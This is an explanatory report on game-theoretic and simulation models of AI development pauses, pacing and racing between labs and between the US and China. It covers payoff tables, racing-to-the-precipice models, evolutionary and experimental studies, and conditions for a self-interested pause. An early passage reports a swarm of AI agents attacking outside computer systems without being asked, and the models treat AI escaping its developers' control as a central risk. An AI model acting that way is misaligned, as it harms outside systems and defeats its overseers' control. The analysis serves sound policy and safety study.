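# AI Development Pauses and Competitive Racing in Scenario Models

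## Pauses, races and scenario models

Companies in the United States and China, backed by their governments, are competing to build more capable AI. Since 2023, a growing number of people in the field, including the heads of some of those companies, have called for a pause or a slowdown. The race and the proposals to interrupt it affect each other. Does fiercer competition than expected make a pause more or less likely, and how does a pause then affect the competition?

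Competition discourages pauses, because a lab that halts for six months loses more ground when its rivals move quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. But competition also speeds up progress, and fast progress can alarm people into wanting a pause. This is roughly what happened to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2023 thought a slowdown made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents from the rival company OpenAI had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to.

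The effect of a pause on the race is just as unclear. Rivals may use the time to catch up, or they may slow down too because they have less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, argues that slower American labs would leave Chinese labs with weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. A forecaster who estimates the chance of a pause and the speed of the race separately, then combines them as if they were unrelated, will misjudge when very capable AI will arrive if the two move together.

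### What counts as a pause

A pause here means halting work that makes the most advanced ("frontier") AI more capable, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Safety research may continue. Pacing means slowing frontier progress according to a rule, without stopping it.

One proposal from the AI Futures Project would require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power to serve outside customers. The rule could either pause or pace AI development, depending on the minimum the government sets. At 100 percent, companies have no computing power left to train new models, so the rule amounts to a pause. At 70 percent, with another 25 percent going to openly published safety research, 5 percent remains for capability work, and the rule is a form of pacing.

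Amodei wants to pace AI development but rejects a pause. One of his later proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has also postponed the start of its next pretraining run (the long first stage of training a model) by six weeks, which does not count as a pause under the definition above. Research continued in the meantime, and Lifland's modelling puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, perhaps slightly more.

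In a one-sided pause, one lab or state stops while its rivals continue. In a joint pause, rivals agree to stop and all keep to the agreement. A follower, meaning a developer or state that is behind in capability, only falls further back if it stops alone, while the leader can stop for some time before rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project judges that the United States leads China by about four to eight months of raw capability, but guesses that China would need around a year to catch up if the United States stopped, since much Chinese progress draws on American models and algorithms.

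### The choice as a game

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In this example, two developers, A and B, can each pause or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are invented, and a higher number is a better result for that player. A's best response to a choice by B is the choice that gives A the highest number. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is A's best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. B faces the same numbers, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had paused. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone,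 and mutual racing is the only one here.

People usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, applied the term to both labs and countries, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in such games, classifies capability races the same way. If the description is right, reassurance by itself is useless, because even a player who is certain that the other will pause does better by racing.

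The game changes if the payoff of 4 for racing alone falls to 2, perhaps because a developer who races alone wins but runs a serious risk of losing control of what it has built. If B pauses, A now prefers pausing (3 against 2). If B races, A still prefers racing (1 against 0). Neither choice is dominant any more, and the game has two Nash equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race. Game theorists call this a trust game, or a stag hunt. Both sides like mutual restraint best, but each will restrain itself only if it expects the other to. If B pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should pause when *p* is above one half. Inspections and credible signals can therefore change A's best choice by raising *p* above that threshold.

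The payoff when both race can also be lowered from 1 to −1, on the view that two rushed projects would probably end in disaster. If B races, A then gets 0 by pausing and −1 by racing. Pausing is now best for A whatever B does.

This last step is too simple, because A also suffers if B's reckless project ends in catastrophe, so the 0 that A gets for pausing alone should fall as well. The result therefore holds only if A's racing makes things worse for A than B's racing already has. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) count the cost of a catastrophe against both states and still find conditions under which each would pause regardless of what the other does, which they name "Safe Harmony". Their model also contains a trust game and a region where racing is the only stable outcome, which includes the prisoner's dilemma as one case. Which of these regions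 the states are in depends mostly on how bad they think a loss of control would be, compared with the prize for winning.

If the 1 were changed to −1 and the 4 stayed the same, the game would be Chicken, in which each side wants to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites earlier work in which the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and trust games are all regions of one family of payoffs. Disputes about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma are therefore disputes about its payoffs, which nobody has measured.

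### Labs and states

A government can change the payoffs for labs on its own territory. Suppose two labs are in the original prisoner's dilemma and a law fines any lab 2 units for racing. The payoff from racing falls from 4 to 2 if the rival pauses, and from 1 to −1 if the rival races. These are the same payoffs as in the game where pausing is best whatever the rival does. The labs don't need to trust each other, but they do need to believe that the government will catch offenders and collect the fine. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose such rules on American companies with very little preparation, using auditors inside the companies, though some of the measures may need action by Congress.

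Labs would struggle to arrange a slowdown among themselves. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that a president might use antitrust law against companies that coordinate, and that if even one major developer didn't join, the risk could remain nearly as high as before.

No higher authority can fine states for breaking an agreement, so an agreement between the United States and China has to be one that each side prefers to keep, given what it can observe of the other and how fast it can respond. The race between labs is also nested inside the race between countries, so from Beijing's perspective a joint pause among American labs is a one-sided pause by the United States. Gan (2026) observes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a government that has brought all its own labs under a common rule still fears falling behind an unrestrained foreign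 rival, and that the rival has the same fear.

In early December 2026, neither race is under binding limits. American labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and the heads of several asked for stricter rules on 30 November, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports no new laws and no real enforcement. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for pacing as "fearmongering". The US and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Their leaders have also agreed that people should make major military decisions involving AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither agreement limits the speed of development.

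### Three kinds of scenario model

In a scenario model, researchers state their assumptions and work out what would follow from them. The model becomes a forecast only when someone assigns probabilities to those assumptions. The work on pauses and races includes three kinds of scenario model.

Some models are sets of equations that researchers solve for equilibrium, like larger versions of the table above with variables in place of invented numbers. Roussel and colleagues use four variables: the gap in capability between two states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled AI, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They then solve for the stable choices. The solution contains no dates, and where there are two equilibria, as in the trust game, the equations don't determine which one the states will reach.

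Simulations supply dates. The modeller sets a starting point and rules for how each quantity changes, and a computer runs them forward month by month. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses computing power, human labour and the help that AI gives to AI research to estimate a range of arrival dates for particular levels of capability. However, simulations often take policy as given, so they leave out whether anyone would choose to pause. Gan combines simulation with game theory, using a simulation to estimate how long a follower needs to catch up, then using that time in a game about whether either side would keep an agreement.

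The remaining kind consists of written scenarios and wargames. *AI 2027* is a written scenario, as is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checks the early predictions in *AI 2027*. In a wargame, participants play governments and companies and react to each other. Both formats can include panic, misreading and domestic politics, which are hard to put into an equation, but each story or session follows only one of many possible paths and doesn't show how likely that path is.

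All of these models rely partly on guesswork. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameter values are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses", and Gan presents the paper's numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. Gan takes the length of takeoff, the risk of catastrophe, the follower's lag and its catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so agreement between the two on these figures is not evidence that they are right.

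### Hazard and takeoff

Many of these models treat a catastrophe, or the collapse of an agreement, as something that could happen in any month. Hazard is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time. At 1 percent a month, a year gives a cumulative hazard *H* of 0.12, and the probability that the event has happened by then is

P = 1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 11 percent.

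The probability is a little under 12 percent because later months count only if the event has not already occurred. The gap grows with larger hazards. A hazard of 10 percent a month adds up to 1.2 over a year, which corresponds to a probability of about 70 percent.

For AI, the hazard depends on how far takeoff has gone, the period in which AI increasingly automates AI research and progress speeds up. This section uses two milestones from the AI Futures Project to delimit takeoff. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project, so that the company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than give up the AI. The second is top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Superhuman AI Researcher falls between the two. It can also choose and interpret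 experiments as well as the best human researchers, so it automates AI research completely.

Gan sets capability at 0 for the Automated Coder and 1 for TED-AI. At full speed, capability rises from 0 to 1 in 18 months, but takes about 15 of them to reach 0.5. A fixed lead in months therefore becomes a larger lead in capability as takeoff proceeds. A follower that stayed six months behind would trail by about 0.06 at the start of takeoff and by more than 0.5 at the end.

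Risk is concentrated in the same way. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and places three quarters of that hazard in the last three months. The average is therefore about 0.02 a month for the first 15 months and 0.35 a month after that. The model also separates the danger of having a powerful system in use, which builds up over time, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause removes the training danger at once, but the danger from systems already in use continues and shrinks only as safety research progresses.

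The AI Futures Project, the source of the 75 percent figure, suggests that regulation based on risk assessment could lower it to around 40 percent. It translates this into a risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three frontier companies, which is correct if each company runs that risk for about 17 months. If the regulation stretched takeoff to 30 months, each company would have to keep its monthly risk near 0.6 percent for the total to stay at 40 percent.

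Takeoff may be close. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI's contribution. In August 2026, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it would likely arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown" (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

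## How competition sets the speed of development

In the games above, each developer either pauses or races. In another family of models, every developer races and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Testing, security and staged releases take time, so a developer can move faster by skimping on them. Developers face a similar temptation to break a pause, because working through a month-long halt could put a developer a month ahead of its rivals, just as skipping tests could.

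### A lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that many later papers extend or dispute. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its progress is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety reduces progress by the same amount. The team with the most progress builds the AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, which is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

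Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the follower lets it win, the follower can expect (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile if

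s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, without tempting the follower to overtake. It would lose the race if it went higher, so it chooses that level, or 1 if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower could win by dropping its safety to 0.2, but winning that way is worth 0.2, the same as accepting defeat (0.5 × 0.4), so it gains nothing by overtaking. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the winner's safety is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the teams are level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. Anything that narrows the lead, such as copying or theft, therefore reduces the level of safety the leader can maintain.

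The name "enmity" is slightly misleading, because *e* also depends on how bad the states think a disaster would be. Suppose two states both value winning at 1, a rival's safe success at 0 and a disaster at −9. Adding 9 to each value and dividing by 10 converts them to the model's scale, where they become 1, 0.9 and 0. Enmity is then only 0.1, and a lead of 0.2 is more than enough for full safety. If they thought a disaster was no worse than losing, enmity would be 1 and, with the same lead, the risk of disaster would be 80 percent. The states are equally hostile to each other in both cases, so in this model warnings about catastrophe can slow a race even if the rivals trust each other no more than before.

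### More racers, more information

Teams may know less than this. Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everything. They draw the capabilities at random from a range between 0 and µ. At µ = 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as it would by moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

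| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The exact percentages mean little because they depend on an assumed rate at which teams can trade safety for progress. The directions of change are more informative. Adding teams raises the risk in every column, and in the last column this is because the leader has a smaller advantage. The average gap between the top two teams is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five.

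The one exception is that extra teams can make the race safer when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. Enmity and µ determine whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own. Knowing everyone's is safer at enmity 0.5 and µ = 1. With two teams at enmity 1 and µ = 2, however, the risk is 42 percent when they know both capabilities and 33 percent when each knows only its own.

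In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that more competitors mean more danger. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, more of it goes to speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does. Beyond a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI. Giving each company more resources always brings the expected arrival forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

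Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the number of competitors by encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help in some environments.

### When luck can decide the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* the higher score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states choose their safety levels as before, but a state whose score is higher by *d* wins only with probability

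P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 5, a state ahead by 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time. At *m* = 50 it wins 99 percent of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

Decisiveness determines how much a state gains by skipping a precaution. If two states are equally capable and both know it, each chooses a safety level of 2/(*m* × *e*) in equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 0.9, they take every precaution when *m* is 2. Their safety falls to 0.44 when *m* is 5 and to 0.22 when *m* is 10, which means a 78 percent chance of disaster. In the 2013 model, the same two states would take no precautions.

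Luck also changes how information affects safety. A state that knows only its own capability takes more care the stronger it is. If it also knows its rival's capability, it takes more care when the two are far apart and less when they are close. Armstrong and colleagues had found that public knowledge of capabilities is generally more dangerous between bitter enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in decisive races. In their simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

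When luck plays a larger part in the race, rivals who can see each other become more careful. They tend to end up with nearly equal scores, where a little extra speed matters most, and a larger role for luck removes much of that speed's value. Rivals who can't see each other usually end up further apart, so luck changes their incentives less.

Inspections complicate the design of a pause, because checking whether a rival has stopped may also reveal how far its development has progressed. In the model, that knowledge makes a race between unequal rivals less intense but can make a close, decisive race more intense.

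Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and rushed to build them. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. They also argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as physicists grew surer that a bomb would work. American, German and Soviet scientists published important results on fission early on, and secrecy and haste came later. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and other causes could explain them.

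Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that *m*, the decisiveness of the AI race, is high when developers can predict what extra effort will achieve. In 2023 they warned against hype about rapid progress, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Their model implies that governments will take fewer precautions if they believe the newer forecasts of full automation in 2027.

Two extensions of the basic model lead states to take fewer precautions. In the basic model only the winner's precautions count, but in practice the loser may also run dangerous tests. Suppose the loser's precautions count for half of overall safety, enmity is 1 and neither state knows any capabilities. Each state then chooses half the safety level it otherwise would (unless the cap of 1 applies), because part of the benefit goes to a rival whose success it doesn't value. The second extension lets states differ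 in how much they mind a disaster. A cautious state then takes fewer precautions against a careless rival than against another cautious one.

A larger lead may not always reduce risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy a technology before making it safe, finds that a follower holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower isn't very capable. So whether a lead improves safety depends on what a follower with little hope of winning decides to do.

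### Developers who copy success

The models so far assume that each racer works out its best reply. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers imitate whoever is doing well, an approach borrowed from evolutionary biology. In its model, 100 developers race each other in pairs. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move faster, for instance at speed 1.5, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned.

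From time to time a developer compares its payoff with another's, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

The parameter β measures how strongly a difference in earnings affects whether one developer copies another's strategy. If β is 0.1 and the other developer earned 10 more, the chance of copying is 73 percent. If both earned the same, it is 50 percent. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how much of the time each strategy dominates the population.

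When the prize for finishing is large and near, a developer's other earnings hardly matter. Suppose two safe developers racing each other each get an average payoff of 1 per round. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast, so each gets 1.5 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that an unsafe developer loses its payoff. Developers as a group therefore do better if all are safe whenever *p* is above one third.

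Safe conduct spreads only at a much higher risk than that. A safe developer gets 1 against another safe one and almost nothing against an unsafe one, which always finishes first. An unsafe developer gets 3 × (1 − *p*) against a safe one, because it takes the whole prize, and 1.5 × (1 − *p*) against another unsafe one. Safe conduct has the advantage only if its two payoffs add up to more than the two unsafe payoffs. This means 1 must be greater than 4.5 × (1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe conduct spreads even though all developers would be better off if everyone were safe. With five developers in each race, the upper limit rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer.

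Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues count unsafe development as the better outcome for everyone, and call this region the innovation zone. That label shouldn't be applied to catastrophic AI risk, because "everyone" means only the developers in the race, and the worst that can happen to them is losing their earnings. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback wipes out the rival's earnings too, and found little difference in short races. But a safe developer that has lost the prize to an unsafe one has little left to lose, and the model still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

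Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it fails in a short race because an unsafe rival gains an advantage in the opening round that the careful developer never makes up. Careful developers do much better in a long race. A prize of 10,000 is worth 100 a step over 100 steps, far more than the 4 that the market pays each round, but only 0.01 a step over a million steps. In the longer race, safe conduct spreads even at some low risks where developers would earn more by being unsafe. In this model, a belief that the finish is close is enough to shift the industry from safe to unsafe conduct.

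### Sanctions and pledges

Sanctions can change which strategy spreads. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, but loses some speed itself. Between the 33 and 78 percent limits, this reduces unsafe conduct, especially if the sanction slows the rival a lot and the safe developer only a little. Below 33 percent, such a sanction also suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited the developers.

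Developers can also reward safe rivals by helping them go faster. Rewards don't hold back low-risk work, but they are usually weaker than sanctions, partly because a developer does best by accepting help and giving none. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a rule that would work even when the risk is unknown. In their model, two developers can both promise to be safe before a race. Only a developer who breaks the promise is punished, and one who refuses to promise is free to take risks. At low risk, developers who refuse dominate. At intermediate risk, the most successful developers are those who promise, keep their word and punish cheats. They also take risks themselves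 when a rival won't promise, so the rival gains no advantage by refusing.

In the model, the arrangement depends on how efficient the sanctions are. When they are inefficient, some developers promise safety and then break their promise. The American labs' voluntary accord so far has no sanctions for breaking it.

A weak safety rule may be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, a legal minimum for the second company's safety leads the first to spend less on safety, which makes the finished product less safe than it would be without the law. A better-chosen minimum can improve safety and leave both companies better off. The paper models a supply chain, so its warning about races is limited to the possibility that developers will do no more than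 a rule requires.

### Races with real players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict by having 338 people play a short race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had made only unsafe moves had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Making fewer unsafe moves reduced that risk in proportion.

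Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The clearest pattern, found in later exploratory analysis, was that players responded to each other. When a player was level with the rival and had just moved safely, the odds that their next move would be unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had moved unsafely.

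The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. This effect applied after both players had moved safely, whereas after a player's own unsafe move, being ahead went with slightly more risk-taking. The experiment therefore better supports the idea that one player's recklessness leads to the other's than the idea that players who are behind are more reckless.

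In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game in groups of up to five. They found no common strategy and no consistent effect of adding players. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their payoffs, and rewording the game could change their moves. Simulated races between AI agents are therefore poor evidence about what labs or governments would do.

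### No option to stop

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing race models for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests and ignoring the social setting in which developers work. None of the race models above lets a racer stop, which is a more serious omission for a study of pauses. A team that chooses full safety in *Racing to the Precipice* is still competing and may still build the AI. A safe developer in the evolutionary models still advances one step every round. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that developers enter the race and leave the option of staying out to future research, while Fernández Domingos and Han list a coordinated slowdown among the things to test next.

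The evolutionary models come closest to a pause when sanctions are very harsh. If punishing a rival slows the punisher as much as the rival, and the punishment is severe enough, both developers come to a standstill and neither finishes. Strategies that punish this way do well across the whole range of conditions where safety would benefit everyone but doesn't spread by itself. However, the standstill is a side effect of the punishment, and the developers can't agree on it beforehand or set a date for resuming work.

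The related model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) includes an agreement to hold back, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, this agreement prevents a race only if the gap between the two is moderate. Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing. They also allow a catastrophe to be worse than losing to a rival. With both changes, their model has four possible strategic situations.

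## When pausing serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues built a model to find out when a self-interested state would pause AI development. People who think a pause is unrealistic usually argue that no such state would stop, because it would lose to one that carried on. In the model, two states choose once, simultaneously, between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. Each wants the best result for itself, regardless of the effect on humanity as a whole.

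### Payoffs and odds

The first state to build superintelligence that stays under control gets a payoff of 1. The other gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* = 1, the loser gets nothing, but if *W* = 0.7, it gets 0.3 because it shares some of the benefits. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*. If *W* = 1 and *C* = 2, the drop from defeat to catastrophe is twice as large as the drop from victory to defeat.

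A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so its AI never escapes control. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. In exchange it gains 0.15 in speed, on the same scale as the leader's initial lead, Δ. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Emery-Xu and colleagues use this formula, with σ equal to 1 divided by the decisiveness of the race. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one of the two states always builds superintelligence, so σ measures how much luck decides which one, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build it.

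Suppose two states, A and B, are level, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 82 percent of the time.

Suppose A is sure that B will pause. Pausing is then worth 0.5 to A, and racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

A is indifferent between pausing and racing when *C* is about 1.6. Above that, A would rather pause, and since B is in the same position, a joint pause is stable.

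If B is racing and A pauses, A has an 18 percent chance of winning safely and an 82 percent chance of losing to B, whose AI may escape control. A's payoff is then 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15*C*. If A races too, a racer is certain to win, and A's payoff is 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better for A only if *C* is above about 8.9.

More generally, let *p* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *b* be 0.15/σ. The state prefers to join a rival's pause if

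C > W(1 − p)(1 − e^(−b)) / 0.15 − 1,

and it prefers to pause even while the rival races if

C > 0.85W(1 − p)(e^b − 1) / 0.15 − 1.

The leader and the follower have different values of *p*, so there are four thresholds.

When the states are level, more luck lowers both thresholds. At σ = 0.2, a state that races alone wins only 68 percent of the time, and the thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. But a leader that is well ahead may need a stronger reason to pause, because more luck gives the follower a better chance of winning. A smaller prize lowers all four thresholds. With σ back at 0.1 and *W* at 0.7, the thresholds for level states are about 0.8 and 5.9.

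Roussel and colleagues' model treats catastrophe as worse than defeat, which they present as a departure from *Racing to the Precipice*. The two models differ less than this suggests, because *W* and *C* affect the choice only through the ratio *W*/(1 + *C*), which is equivalent to enmity in the older model.

### Four worlds

The thresholds divide the possible situations into four "worlds", according to which outcomes are stable. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is a joint pause. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these ranges of *C*:

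| Leader's lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| **0.1** | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| **0.2** | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Preemption is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma when neither state has a lead. With a lead of 0.1 and *C* at 2, it differs slightly because the leader would prefer to pause if the follower did. The follower prefers to race whatever the leader does, so the leader races too.

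Subversion appears once the lead is about as large as the speed gained by racing. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can pause, let the follower gain 0.15, and still win 62 percent of the time. Racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, so it will race unless it thinks catastrophe is much worse than defeat.

A lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. For level states, a joint pause becomes stable at a *C* of 1.6, but a lead of 0.2 raises this threshold to 3.6 because the follower needs a stronger reason to stop. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the range of *C* in which both must race is widest at a lead of about 0.13, where it extends to 3.1, although they write that the temptation to sprint peaks when states are level. At a lead of 0.13, the follower has a lot to gain by racing, and the leader isn't yet far enough ahead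 to ignore it.

### A pause with a winner

When both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and wins the prize. Even a state that pauses while its rival races has an 18 percent chance of coming first, which would be impossible if it had actually stopped. "Pause" here is closer to slow, careful development, or to a temporary halt until the safety problem is solved, followed by a race without danger.

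It also assumes that pausing removes all of the risk. If a winner that had paused still had a 5 percent chance of losing control, the threshold for a joint pause between level states would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7.

A lasting halt changes the game more. Suppose nobody builds superintelligence if both states halt, and each state values this outcome at 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat. A state that races alone is certain to build it first, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If *C* is above about 2.3, the joint halt is stable and the game is still a trust game.

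Safe Harmony does not arise in this version of the game. If B races, A gets −0.15*C* by halting and 0.425 − 0.15*C* by racing. A faces the same 15 percent risk of catastrophe either way, so the catastrophe term cancels out, and racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is because it gives A a chance to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same cancellation in a game about timing. States that strongly fear catastrophe may have good reason to develop AI slowly while a rival races, but in this version of the game they have no selfish reason to stop altogether.

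### How large the risk is, and how large it seems

The 15 percent is a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues support with surveys of AI researchers. In these surveys, the median forecast of human extinction is often around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters on that scale. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. All these estimates concern the danger of advanced AI in general, not the danger that racing adds compared with pausing, which is the quantity the model requires.

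The figure also sets both the risk of racing and the speed gained by it. For level states at σ = 0.1, the game is a trust game when *C* is between 2.9 and 5.2 if the figure is 5 percent, and between 0.6 and 21 if it is 30 percent. A higher figure makes a joint pause easier to sustain but a lone pause harder to justify, because a rival that takes bigger risks also moves faster. If the risk doubled to 30 percent and the speed advantage stayed the same, both thresholds would fall, to 0.3 and 3.1.

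States act on the risk they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging. They cite open letters that leading researchers signed in 2023 and the safety institutes that governments began to set up after a summit in Britain. They also cite polls from 2023 in which 43 percent of respondents were worried about extinction and 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity.

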